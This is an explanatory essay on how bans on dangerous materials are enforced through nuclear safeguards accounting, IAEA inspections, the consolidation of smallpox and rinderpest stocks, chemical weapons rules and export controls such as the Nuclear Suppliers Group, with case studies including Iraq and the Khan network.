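Accuracy is the main problem at reprocessing plants, where plutonium moves through pipes and tanks in solution. According to Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), the plant then nearing completion at Rokkasho in northern Japan could separate up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent on that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so an inspector could conclude almost nothing from a year-end shortfall of 8 kg.

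Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in an influential paper of 1990. He used the IAEA's own formula for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect, which Lyman gives as

*E* = 3.29 × σ × *A*,

where σ is the relative error of the measurements and *A* the plutonium passing through the plant between one full inventory and the next. For Rokkasho, with a 1 per cent error and one inventory a year, Miller's answer was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

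Miller's figure is about three times the simple 80 kg because he required more certainty. To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the typical error. For a real loss to trigger that alarm 95 per cent of the time, it has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 times the typical error, for a total of 3.29 times. Miller also used a slightly lower throughput, about 7,500 kg. If the typical error is 80 kg and errors follow a bell curve, the alarm has about a 6 per cent chance of sounding when 8 kg is missing, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is.

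The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared that a similar amount, 200 to 300 kg of plutonium a year, might go unaccounted for, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on a proposed nuclear trade agreement with Japan. The IAEA had acknowledged that it could not meet its goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants, and had adopted a looser standard based on what its instruments could do. It later dropped that standard too, which Lyman suspects helped to hide how poor the accounting was.

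He also describes what happened at real plants. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, so much powder had stuck to the equipment by 1994 that the MUF reached about 69 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its sealed work boxes and measure the residue, but the operator resisted until a campaign group publicised the gap. It then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced the MUF to under 10 kg. In Britain, a broken pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium over about eight months before anyone noticed. The material accounts gave the first sign, because several of the plant's safety indicators were faulty, but it came far too late for a system meant to detect 8 kg missing within a month.

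Neither case involved a known diversion, but the accounts alone were not enough to rule one out, and everyone had to wait for an innocent explanation.

Miller calculated that more frequent inventories, taken weekly, could reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity, because 1 per cent of a week's output is small. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate the contents of pipes and tanks while the plant was running, and those estimates are less accurate. Seals on plutonium tanks and cameras over fuel ponds partly make up for this, though Kuperman and colleagues point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes and valves for either.

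Inspectors could also lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. Lyman favours this, arguing that people put up with far more sensitive airport screening after the attacks of September 2001. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Both points are reasonable, and cheaper, more accurate measurement would ease the dispute more than a different threshold would.

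Mass surveillance would not help with this weakness, because listening to a country's telephone calls does not reveal how much plutonium is stuck in a pipe. Vetting a plant's staff might help prevent theft by insiders, but it affects a few thousand people at most. The more direct remedy is to have fewer plants that separate plutonium.

### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash project to make a bomb from this fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and sent in inspectors with much wider powers. They uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium,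 some of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had never entered.

The accounts had been correct for the material they covered. Routine inspectors could go only to the agreed strategic points, and better measurements there would not have revealed a building Iraq had not declared. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion and the state's agreement. It also had little information of its own about where to look.

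In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to take two years. The IAEA's glossary divides the proposals into measures the agency could adopt under its existing powers and measures that required new powers from states. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign.

One of the new methods was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. Nuclear work sheds these particles, and their composition can show what a plant has been doing. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4 per cent and a particle is 60 per cent uranium-235, the operator has to explain where it came from. A network of 26 qualified laboratories, drawn from the IAEA, the European Commission and 13 countries, analyses nuclear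 and environmental samples. The IAEA collected 600 environmental samples in 2023.

The Additional Protocol also requires states to declare much more, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. It gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside the old strategic points, with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask for access to another building there within two hours, or sooner in exceptional cases.

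These powers have limits. The protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors have to be selective or have a question to resolve. A state can ask for managed access, which lets it cover sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still do their job. If it cannot provide access to a place, it must try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, such as letting them visit a neighbouring site. Sampling the air or soil over a wide area would need approval from the IAEA's governing board. Inspectors use complementary access fairly rarely. They did so 183 times in 2018, in about 6 per cent of all verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

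Iraq is good evidence that monitoring declared materials is not enough when a government is willing to build a second, secret programme. It is weaker evidence that a ban requires watching everyone. The IAEA had lacked the right to enter more buildings, the means to test dust and information about where to go. It got all three without monitoring the Iraqi population, which Saddam Hussein's police were already watching closely for their own purposes.

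It is uncertain whether the new powers are enough. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not ensure that every undeclared activity would be discovered. The protocol is also voluntary, and 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force by June 2025.

### Looking for the routes to a bomb

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so the IAEA currently uses acquisition path analysis to decide where to look. Analysts list every technically plausible route by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of plutonium or HEU metal, then work out what they would need to observe to detect each step. In the glossary's example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site.

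The analysts estimate how long each route would take, given the state's existing plants, equipment and skills. For hidden facilities, they use a standard model that experts from member states helped to design. They call a route near term if it would take up to two years, medium term if it would take two to five, and long term if it would take more. Short routes, and those involving sensitive material such as separated plutonium, get higher detection goals and more inspection. The length of the route is an estimate of *A*, the time the cheat needs, in the inequality for timely verification.

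The next stage is to set a target for detecting each step. The overall chance of detection grows with each step of a route, as it does with each year of a secret programme. In an invented example, a route has three steps and inspectors have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each one. Their chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. A team for each country then chooses inspections, camera checks, satellite images and other measures to meet the targets at the lowest cost.

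In this analysis, the IAEA ignores whether a government seems to want a bomb. Two countries with the same technology, agreements and record with the agency should get the same treatment even if only one has hostile neighbours. This makes the system fairer and more acceptable to states, but inspectors may spend time on countries that few people suspect. By June 2025 the IAEA had applied a revised version of the method to 45 states. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

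When the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may reduce checks at declared plants, on the grounds that diverted material would still need a secret facility and inspectors would find it. Kuperman and colleagues worry about this reduction because they doubt that inspectors can be so sure of finding a secret facility, and because a state might send the material to another country for processing. In the invented example, inspectors' overall chance of detection falls to 75 per cent if the last step takes place at a site they have no chance of finding. It falls to 60 per cent if the IAEA also relaxes its checks on the first step so that it catches a diversion there only 20 per cent of the time. Better searches for secret plants are therefore a poor reason to count declared material less carefully.

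### The size of the system

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals checked and over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). By July 2026 there were 192 states under safeguards (Madden, *Viewpoint*, 2026).

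The staff is small for a job of this size. In 2022 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 870 people, including about 275 inspectors who regularly went into the field. In 2023 inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, counting travel and rest, or about 11 days for each location under safeguards. The department's equipment cost more than €259 million, and its regular budget was around €150 million a year in the early 2020s. By 2018 the material under safeguards already came to more than 212,000 significant quantities. About half the states under safeguards have so little nuclear material that they qualify for simplified arrangements, so most of the effort goes to the rest.

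Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, and the wording depends on how much it could check. Its strongest conclusion is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 2024 it reached this conclusion for 75 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol. For another 61 states with the protocol, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still assessing whether anything was undeclared. It concluded the same for 31 states without the protocol. It drew narrower conclusions for the five recognised nuclear powers and for India, Israel and Pakistan, which accept safeguards only on particular facilities or materials. It drew no conclusion for 15 states with an outdated form of the simplified arrangements.

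The results for 2025 were similar. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, reported that 75 states received the strongest verdict and 63 were still under assessment. In *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), delivered at the same meeting, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asked the IAEA to publish its Safeguards Statement for the year. Both statements also said that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, including highly enriched uranium. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that inspectors had been unable to visit the sites affected by the war of June 2025.

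## Keeping dangerous materials in few hands

A material is easier to count when fewer places hold it. A government worried about misuse can watch everyone who might acquire the material, or it can gather the material into a few buildings and watch those. The second approach reduces *N*, the number of people able to break a ban, without monitoring most of the population. The burden falls on the laboratories, facilities or states authorised to hold the material.

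### An international owner for uranium

The most ambitious version of this idea dates from early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, drew up a plan for international control. Their plan, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They saw "no prospect for security" in a treaty that outlawed the bomb and relied only on inspectors to enforce it.

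The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to do the dangerous work itself. According to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, its first purpose would be to bring the world's uranium and thorium under "complete control" by owning or leasing the deposits. It would also keep surveying for new ones. Nations could continue activities the report classed as safe. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not need to work out what the uranium was for, because the mine itself would be the violation. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants also wanted the authority to do advanced research, since an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

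President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the original report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to prohibit atomic weapons. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's proposals that December, ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented adoption, according to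 the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Baruch asked Stalin to accept foreign control of Soviet mines and give up his veto while the Americans kept their bombs. Stalin also had his own bomb project, which produced its first test in 1949. The plan therefore failed before anyone could find out whether the monitoring worked. Later, much more modest efforts left ownership with states and tried to reduce the number of places that held particular materials.

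### Removing highly enriched uranium

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied many countries with research reactors, a lot of which ran on HEU. Both suppliers later supported converting these reactors to fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent. Because this fuel has a lower share of uranium-235, engineers must usually fit more uranium into the same space, so some reactors had to wait for denser fuel. Once a reactor has been converted or shut down, its HEU can go back to the supplier, which can store or dilute it. In its 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) asked for money to continue this work at reactors and at plants making medical isotopes.

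Conversion gives inspectors more time, because a well-prepared state would then need months instead of days or weeks to turn its uranium into bomb parts. This makes *A* in the timeliness inequality much longer, even without another inspection. A thief without an enrichment plant could not make a bomb from the new fuel.

The best-known removal, Project Sapphire, took HEU from a metal plant rather than a research reactor. When the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan was left with about 600 kg of HEU, roughly 20 significant quantities, at the plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. Its government told the Americans, who sent a team to pack the uranium, flew it to Delaware in November 1994 and took it by road to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The operation was secret, but it depended on Kazakhstan's consent.

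Most later removals were smaller. By about 2015, 28 countries and Taiwan had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to become free of highly enriched uranium (HEU), according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*. The fuel from Uzbekistan had come from Russia, and the two governments cooperated to return it. A later shipment cleared a research facility at Kyoto University of HEU, according to NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan*.

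In May 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) finished removing 13.5 kg of uranium from a Venezuelan reactor whose research had ended in 1991. Once the US and Venezuelan governments were cooperating, a team took the uranium out of the reactor within six weeks of first visiting the site. NNSA (2026) reports that since 1996 the agency has removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries. That total excludes Project Sapphire, which took place before 1996.

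The removals hardly reduced the largest stocks of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The United States and Russia each keep hundreds of tonnes, mostly for weapons and naval reactors. Concentration can also make a single theft more serious. The fuel removed from Venezuela contained less than one significant quantity, so a thief would have had to rob other sites to get enough for a bomb, whereas a central store may hold enough for many. Moving HEU is therefore safer only if the new custodian guards it much better than the old one or dilutes it soon after it arrives.

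### Smallpox virus: from 75 laboratories to two

A custodian or a thief can grow more of a virus from one vial, which neither could do with uranium. As the World Health Organization (WHO) came close to eradicating smallpox in the 1970s, laboratories were becoming the most likely source of new cases. In 1975, 75 laboratories held *Variola*, the virus that causes the disease, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. By 1984 only two held it, one in Moscow and one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta.

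Virologists were not always careful with smallpox. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in WHO's history of the eradication campaign, describes two researchers in the 1950s who kept a patient's scabs in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard and tested one each year. In 1973 an infection from a London laboratory led to two deaths. Britain held an inquiry and tightened its safety rules.

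Five years later, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. Nobody had caught the disease naturally anywhere in the world for ten months. Shooter (1980), in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, considered whether the virus had travelled through the air, on equipment or with a person, but reached no definite conclusion. A court later dismissed a case against the university, and the route remains unexplained. The laboratory had official approval to work with smallpox. Four of the six investigators belonged to the advisory group that had recommended this approval, so they were partly examining their own group's judgement.

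Parker's death put pressure on the laboratories that still had the virus. In April 1979, officials from seven countries and scientists from the eight remaining laboratories met in Geneva to discuss safety and what to do with unused stocks. By 1982 the other laboratories had stopped working with the virus.

Simple arithmetic supports their decision. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, independently of the others. With 75 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

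1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 53%.

With two laboratories, the total risk is about 2 per cent. The figure of 1 per cent per laboratory is invented, and a repository that does more of the world's smallpox research might be riskier than an average laboratory. Even so, each repository would have to be more than 30 times as dangerous as one of the old laboratories for the total risk to be as high as it was before.

The Russian repository has since moved to the VECTOR institute near Novosibirsk. Under the rules in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), only the two repositories may work with live smallpox virus, and they need WHO's permission for each project. No other laboratory may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome, and nobody may try to produce live virus from DNA. These are recommendations, which governments have to write into their own laws or safety guidelines.

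WHO is supposed to inspect both repositories every two years, but the dates in its *Biosafety inspection reports* show that it has not always done so. Its inspectors visited VECTOR in early 2019, then not again until October 2023, and returned in November 2025. At the CDC in spring 2026, they found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

### Rinderpest: more custodians and less virus

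Rinderpest, or cattle plague, is the only other viral disease that people have eradicated. After it was declared eradicated in 2011, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) began reducing the laboratory stocks. In 2012, 44 laboratories in 35 countries had the virus, according to WOAH (2025). The number of laboratories had fallen to 12 by 2023.

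This system allows facilities in seven countries to hold rinderpest virus material, so no two powers have a monopoly. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution for its annual assembly, lists eight approved facilities, in Ethiopia, China, India, Japan, the United States, Britain and France. Each must keep an inventory, report every year, pay for its own inspections, and ask FAO and WOAH before experimenting with the virus or sending it elsewhere. The facilities are also supposed to keep reducing what they hold. The resolution treats only vaccines, vaccine strains and the materials for making vaccine as essential, so the facilities should get rid of samples from past outbreaks.

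Some scientists objected that destroying the samples would lose information. The compromise was to record the genetic sequence of each sample before destroying it, and the Pirbright Institute in England led the first such project. France has destroyed everything except its vaccines. The programme reduces the risk of an accident with a stored sample, but the sequences are public, and WOAH notes that scientists could use them to recreate the virus "with relative ease".

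Four of the 12 institutions still lacked approval in 2025. WOAH knew about them and encouraged them to destroy their samples or apply for approval. More surveillance would not have helped, because WOAH could not order them to comply.

### One small plant per state

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same idea within each country. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents. These have few peaceful uses, but states may keep small amounts for research, medicine and protection, such as testing gas masks. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may never have more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It must normally make them at a "single small-scale facility" with equipment too small for industrial production.

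Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must give the treaty's inspectors the plant's exact location and a detailed description. For a new plant, it must do this at least 180 days before opening. Each year the state also reports what the plant made and what it expects to make the next year. Inspectors visit the plant and can install instruments there. A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member of the treaty, normally after 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

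Besides the single plant, a second site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and other approved sites may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it. These thresholds make sense against an army, which would need far more than a tonne for a war, but they offer less protection against someone planning a single murder. The negotiators evidently decided that inspecting every research laboratory was not worth the trouble, much as Nitze accepted that a few missiles might stay hidden.

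### Stocks that nobody remembered

Custody works only for stocks that someone has declared or found. In 2014 a researcher came across decades-old vials in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. Of the 16 vials that were labelled smallpox or looked suspicious, six contained live virus, including a previously unrecorded strain. WHO staff and other witnesses watched the samples being destroyed after the CDC had finished testing them.

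The United States had been one of the two official custodians of the smallpox virus for three decades. *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, in The Scientist, quotes a review for NIH, which found that neither NIH nor the Food and Drug Administration had made any one person fully responsible for the room and its contents. Staff knew whom to call in an emergency, but nobody worried about the abandoned samples. Monitoring the staff's phone calls would not have revealed the vials, because nobody was talking about them and somebody had to open the boxes and read the labels to find them.

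Laboratories have also held smallpox without realising it. Between 1964 and 1975, scientists in the Netherlands and Moscow reported what seemed to be a new virus in samples from monkeys and other animals. WHO's history concludes that it was smallpox virus, and that the samples had probably picked it up in the laboratory. An honest declaration of either laboratory's smallpox stocks would therefore have omitted these samples.

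There is little public information about what happened to some of the old smallpox stocks. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, points out that WHO's available records do not distinguish the countries that destroyed their virus from those that sent it elsewhere. A state could also have kept some back, and inspectors at Atlanta and Novosibirsk would not find out.

The episode that best supports the argument for watching everyone happened in China, where some traditional practitioners deliberately infected people with smallpox material to protect them from worse disease. Several kept supplies in sealed jars and caused outbreaks in the north of the country in the early 1960s, years after the last reported cases there. They were private individuals with no laboratory to inspect. Even so, the authorities dealt with the source after the outbreaks exposed it, and China has recorded no case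 since 1965. WHO did not hear about these outbreaks until 1984. China under Mao was a police state, so the episode cannot show that a free society would have managed as well, but the police state had not prevented the outbreaks either.

### Trusting the custodians

Reducing the number of custodians makes each one more important. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it hosted one of the two smallpox repositories. WHO's inspectors assess safety and security using a general standard for managing laboratory risks. They may find a faulty air filter or a badly trained guard, but they cannot tell what a government is doing in another building.

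Destroying the official stocks would remove the need for this trust. WHO's member states decided in the 1990s that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but kept delaying this to allow more research. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that live virus was still needed to develop antiviral drugs, but no longer for vaccines. The committee was divided over diagnostic tests. By 2024 it had reached a consensus that the virus should be kept, partly because the research also helps against mpox, a related disease. The member states endorsed this, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research*, and plan to revisit the question by 2029.

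Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argued for keeping the stocks because the virus changes the human immune response in ways that scientists barely understand. He added that laboratories could now recreate smallpox anyway. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* accepted that this might make destruction pointless, but still argued for destroying the stocks because researchers had largely completed the work that WHO had approved. It also argued that other states might use the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own, and that any new case after destruction would have to be deliberate.

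The last point is too strong, because a forgotten vial like the ones found at NIH could still cause an accident. The rest of the disagreement depends on how useful the research is and how hard it would be to make the virus again.

### When the material can be made again

A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta provided some evidence on the second question. It built a complete horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people, using DNA from commercial suppliers. Evans told WHO's smallpox committee about the work in 2016, the press reported it in 2017, and a journal published it in January 2018. It was the first published synthesis of a virus so closely related to smallpox.

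Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, warned that the same approach would let someone get around the system of two repositories. He also criticised how the decision had been made. Evans sat on the WHO committee, but his team did not ask for its approval and told it only after finishing the work. The stated aim was a safer vaccine, yet the CDC later said it would have shared its own horsepox sample. Inglesby wanted special review before such experiments begin, because journal editors see them only after they are finished.

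In their reply, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) conceded that synthesis "compromises this approach for securing any agent". They defended controls on other grounds. The work still took advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. Governments could also regulate the product, as Canada does by making it a crime to possess smallpox virus, and DNA suppliers already screened orders. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, agreed that publishing the horsepox work had not greatly changed the likelihood of smallpox returning.

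Experts disagreed about how rare the skill was. WHO's 2019 report referred to "common laboratory procedures", while Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on its committee, said the horsepox paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Noyce and Evans reported that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. Their defence was reasonable in 2018, but it gets weaker as the work becomes cheaper and easier. A law against possession helps only if someone can discover violations, which is harder when the virus need not come from a known stock.

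WHO also prepares in case custody fails. In 2019 it had 2.8 million doses of smallpox vaccine in Switzerland and pledges of 27 million more, and it estimated that the world had 600 to 700 million doses in all. Vaccination after an outbreak would not prevent the first cases, but it could keep a violation from becoming a global disaster, so the ban would not have to stop every violation.

Highly enriched uranium, unlike some viruses, cannot be rebuilt from a published genetic sequence. A government that has given up its stock can make more, but it needs uranium, an enrichment plant with specialised machines, and usually several years. Many of those machines and their parts come from abroad, so exporting countries have another chance to stop it.

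## Export controls agreed among supplier countries

A government that cannot make centrifuges on its own has to import them or the machines and parts to build them. Export controls let the seller's government block the sale. This achieves little if a firm in another country will sell the same product, so exporting countries have formed supplier regimes, which are informal groups that apply a common list of controlled goods.

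### One licence application

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the export control regime for nuclear goods. A firm in a member country that wants to sell a computer-controlled machine tool to a factory abroad must first check whether the tool is on its government's control list. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the NSG's account of its work, circulated by the IAEA, describes the two lists that members copy into national law. The "trigger list" covers goods designed specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, and selling them triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The dual-use list covers goods that ordinary industry also buys. Its entries are narrow, so a very accurate machine tool may need a licence when a less accurate one does not.

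If the tool is on the list, the firm applies for a licence and names the customer and the purpose. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, officials then consider whether the tool suits the declared use, whether the customer has taken part in secret procurement, and whether the customer's country could stop someone from passing the tool on. Goods on the trigger list go through more checks. According to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements*, one British office confirms that the goods need a licence, and another checks the sale against the NSG's rules and may need formal assurances from the buyer's government to do so.

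The exporter's own government decides whether to license a sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does not vote on individual licences. If the government refuses, it notifies the other members. Another member that receives an application for the same dual-use sale is supposed to consult the government that refused before approving it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut policy". A member can still approve the sale after consulting, so the policy is weaker than a veto.

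Some simple arithmetic shows why sharing refusals matters. Suppose ten countries make a suitable tool, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of recognising and refusing a sale to a weapons programme. A buyer who tries all ten has a

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of finding a seller. If every country follows the first one's refusal, the buyer succeeds only when the first country makes a mistake, which happens 5 per cent of the time.

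A weapons programme may also need goods that are not on any list. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted a "catch-all" rule to cover them. Under its *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023), members should require a licence for unlisted goods that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. Some European Union countries also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such use, and the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) publishes their rules. The catch-all makes exporters partly responsible for noticing odd orders, since they know their customers better than officials do.

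Under export controls, officials monitor transactions. They see licence applications, customs data and the names of foreign customers, but learn nothing about people who don't export anything. Most exporters don't need a licence. In 2024 EU governments authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, about 3 per cent of the goods sold outside the Union, and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

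### How the groups began

Western governments set up the first such group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Most later groups tried to stop particular kinds of weapon from spreading to any country.

| Group | Since | What prompted it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949, until 1994 | The Cold War | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial goods for communist countries |
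| Zangger Committee | 1971 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that nuclear exports need safeguards | Goods made specially for nuclear use |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Goods made specially for nuclear use and, since 1992, dual-use goods |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons |
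| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | The spread of ballistic missiles | Missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and their parts |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The end of CoCom | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods |

India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London the next year to agree on stricter conditions for nuclear sales, and the group published its guidelines in 1978. It then did almost nothing until 1991. After it emerged that Iraq had used dual-use imports in its secret nuclear programme, the group added a list of controlled dual-use goods. It also stopped members from selling trigger-list goods to any state without nuclear weapons unless that state accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

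Iraq bought many of the ingredients for its poison gas from Western companies, often legally. The Australia Group was formed to stop this trade, and its members still compare lists of chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses, such as making dyes, but can also be used to make weapons. Like the NSG, it was formed only after a buyer had exposed gaps in the existing rules.

CoCom had 17 members when they began negotiating its replacement in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Any member could block another's sale to a communist country. The replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members, including Russia and other former targets of CoCom's controls. It has much less power over its members and gives none of them a veto over individual sales.

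### The Khan network

The worst failure of export controls began with the theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs. British, Dutch and German partners had founded the company in 1971, and it was developing centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and reported him. When Khan went home at the end of 1975, he took centrifuge designs with him and knew well which firms made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

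Khan ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and bought much of its equipment from European firms. Around 1987 he and his contacts began selling as well. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) lists Libya, Iran and North Korea as the countries the technology reached after Pakistan. Iran bought designs and parts in the late 1980s and again in the 1990s. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges. Libya, the most ambitious customer, started buying in 1997. It received about 20 complete machines and parts for 200 more, ordered 10,000 of a better model, and acquired documents on warhead design.

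The network consisted of perhaps a few dozen engineers, dealers and manufacturers in several countries. Its trading companies were in Dubai, and a factory in Malaysia made parts for the Libyan order. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG, and neither had effective laws against this trade. The NSG wrote its rules on the assumption that sensitive goods would come from its members, but the network arranged to make many of them elsewhere. Khan's status as a national hero also protected him. Pakistan's government denied knowing about the sales, though many outsiders doubt that he could have shipped centrifuges abroad without the army's help.

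American and British intelligence officers had penetrated the network by about 2000, and kept watching to learn how far it extended. In October 2003 a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto at the Americans' request, and officials there removed five containers. They missed another, which reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it.

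By then Libya was disclosing everything. Muammar Gaddafi's government had approached the British in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, to discuss giving up its weapons programmes. The seizure then made the centrifuge project very hard to deny. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American aircraft soon took the most sensitive equipment to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* has a photograph of President Bush inspecting it there. The Libyans also named their suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

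Khan's network ran for more than 15 years, which shows that the controls worked poorly but is much weaker evidence that enforcement needs mass surveillance. Governments identified the right people early on but lacked the laws, or in some cases the will, to stop them. Veerman had reported Khan, a court had tried him, and intelligence officers later knew who the main dealers were.

### Stopping ships and binding every state

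The United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003, a few months before the BBC China sailed. More than a hundred governments now support it. They promise to search suspicious cargoes in their own ports and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flags. The initiative has no staff or headquarters and creates no new legal powers, so its members still need the flag state's consent or some other legal ground to board a ship at sea. Some American officials credited it with the BBC China seizure, while others said the operation had begun separately.

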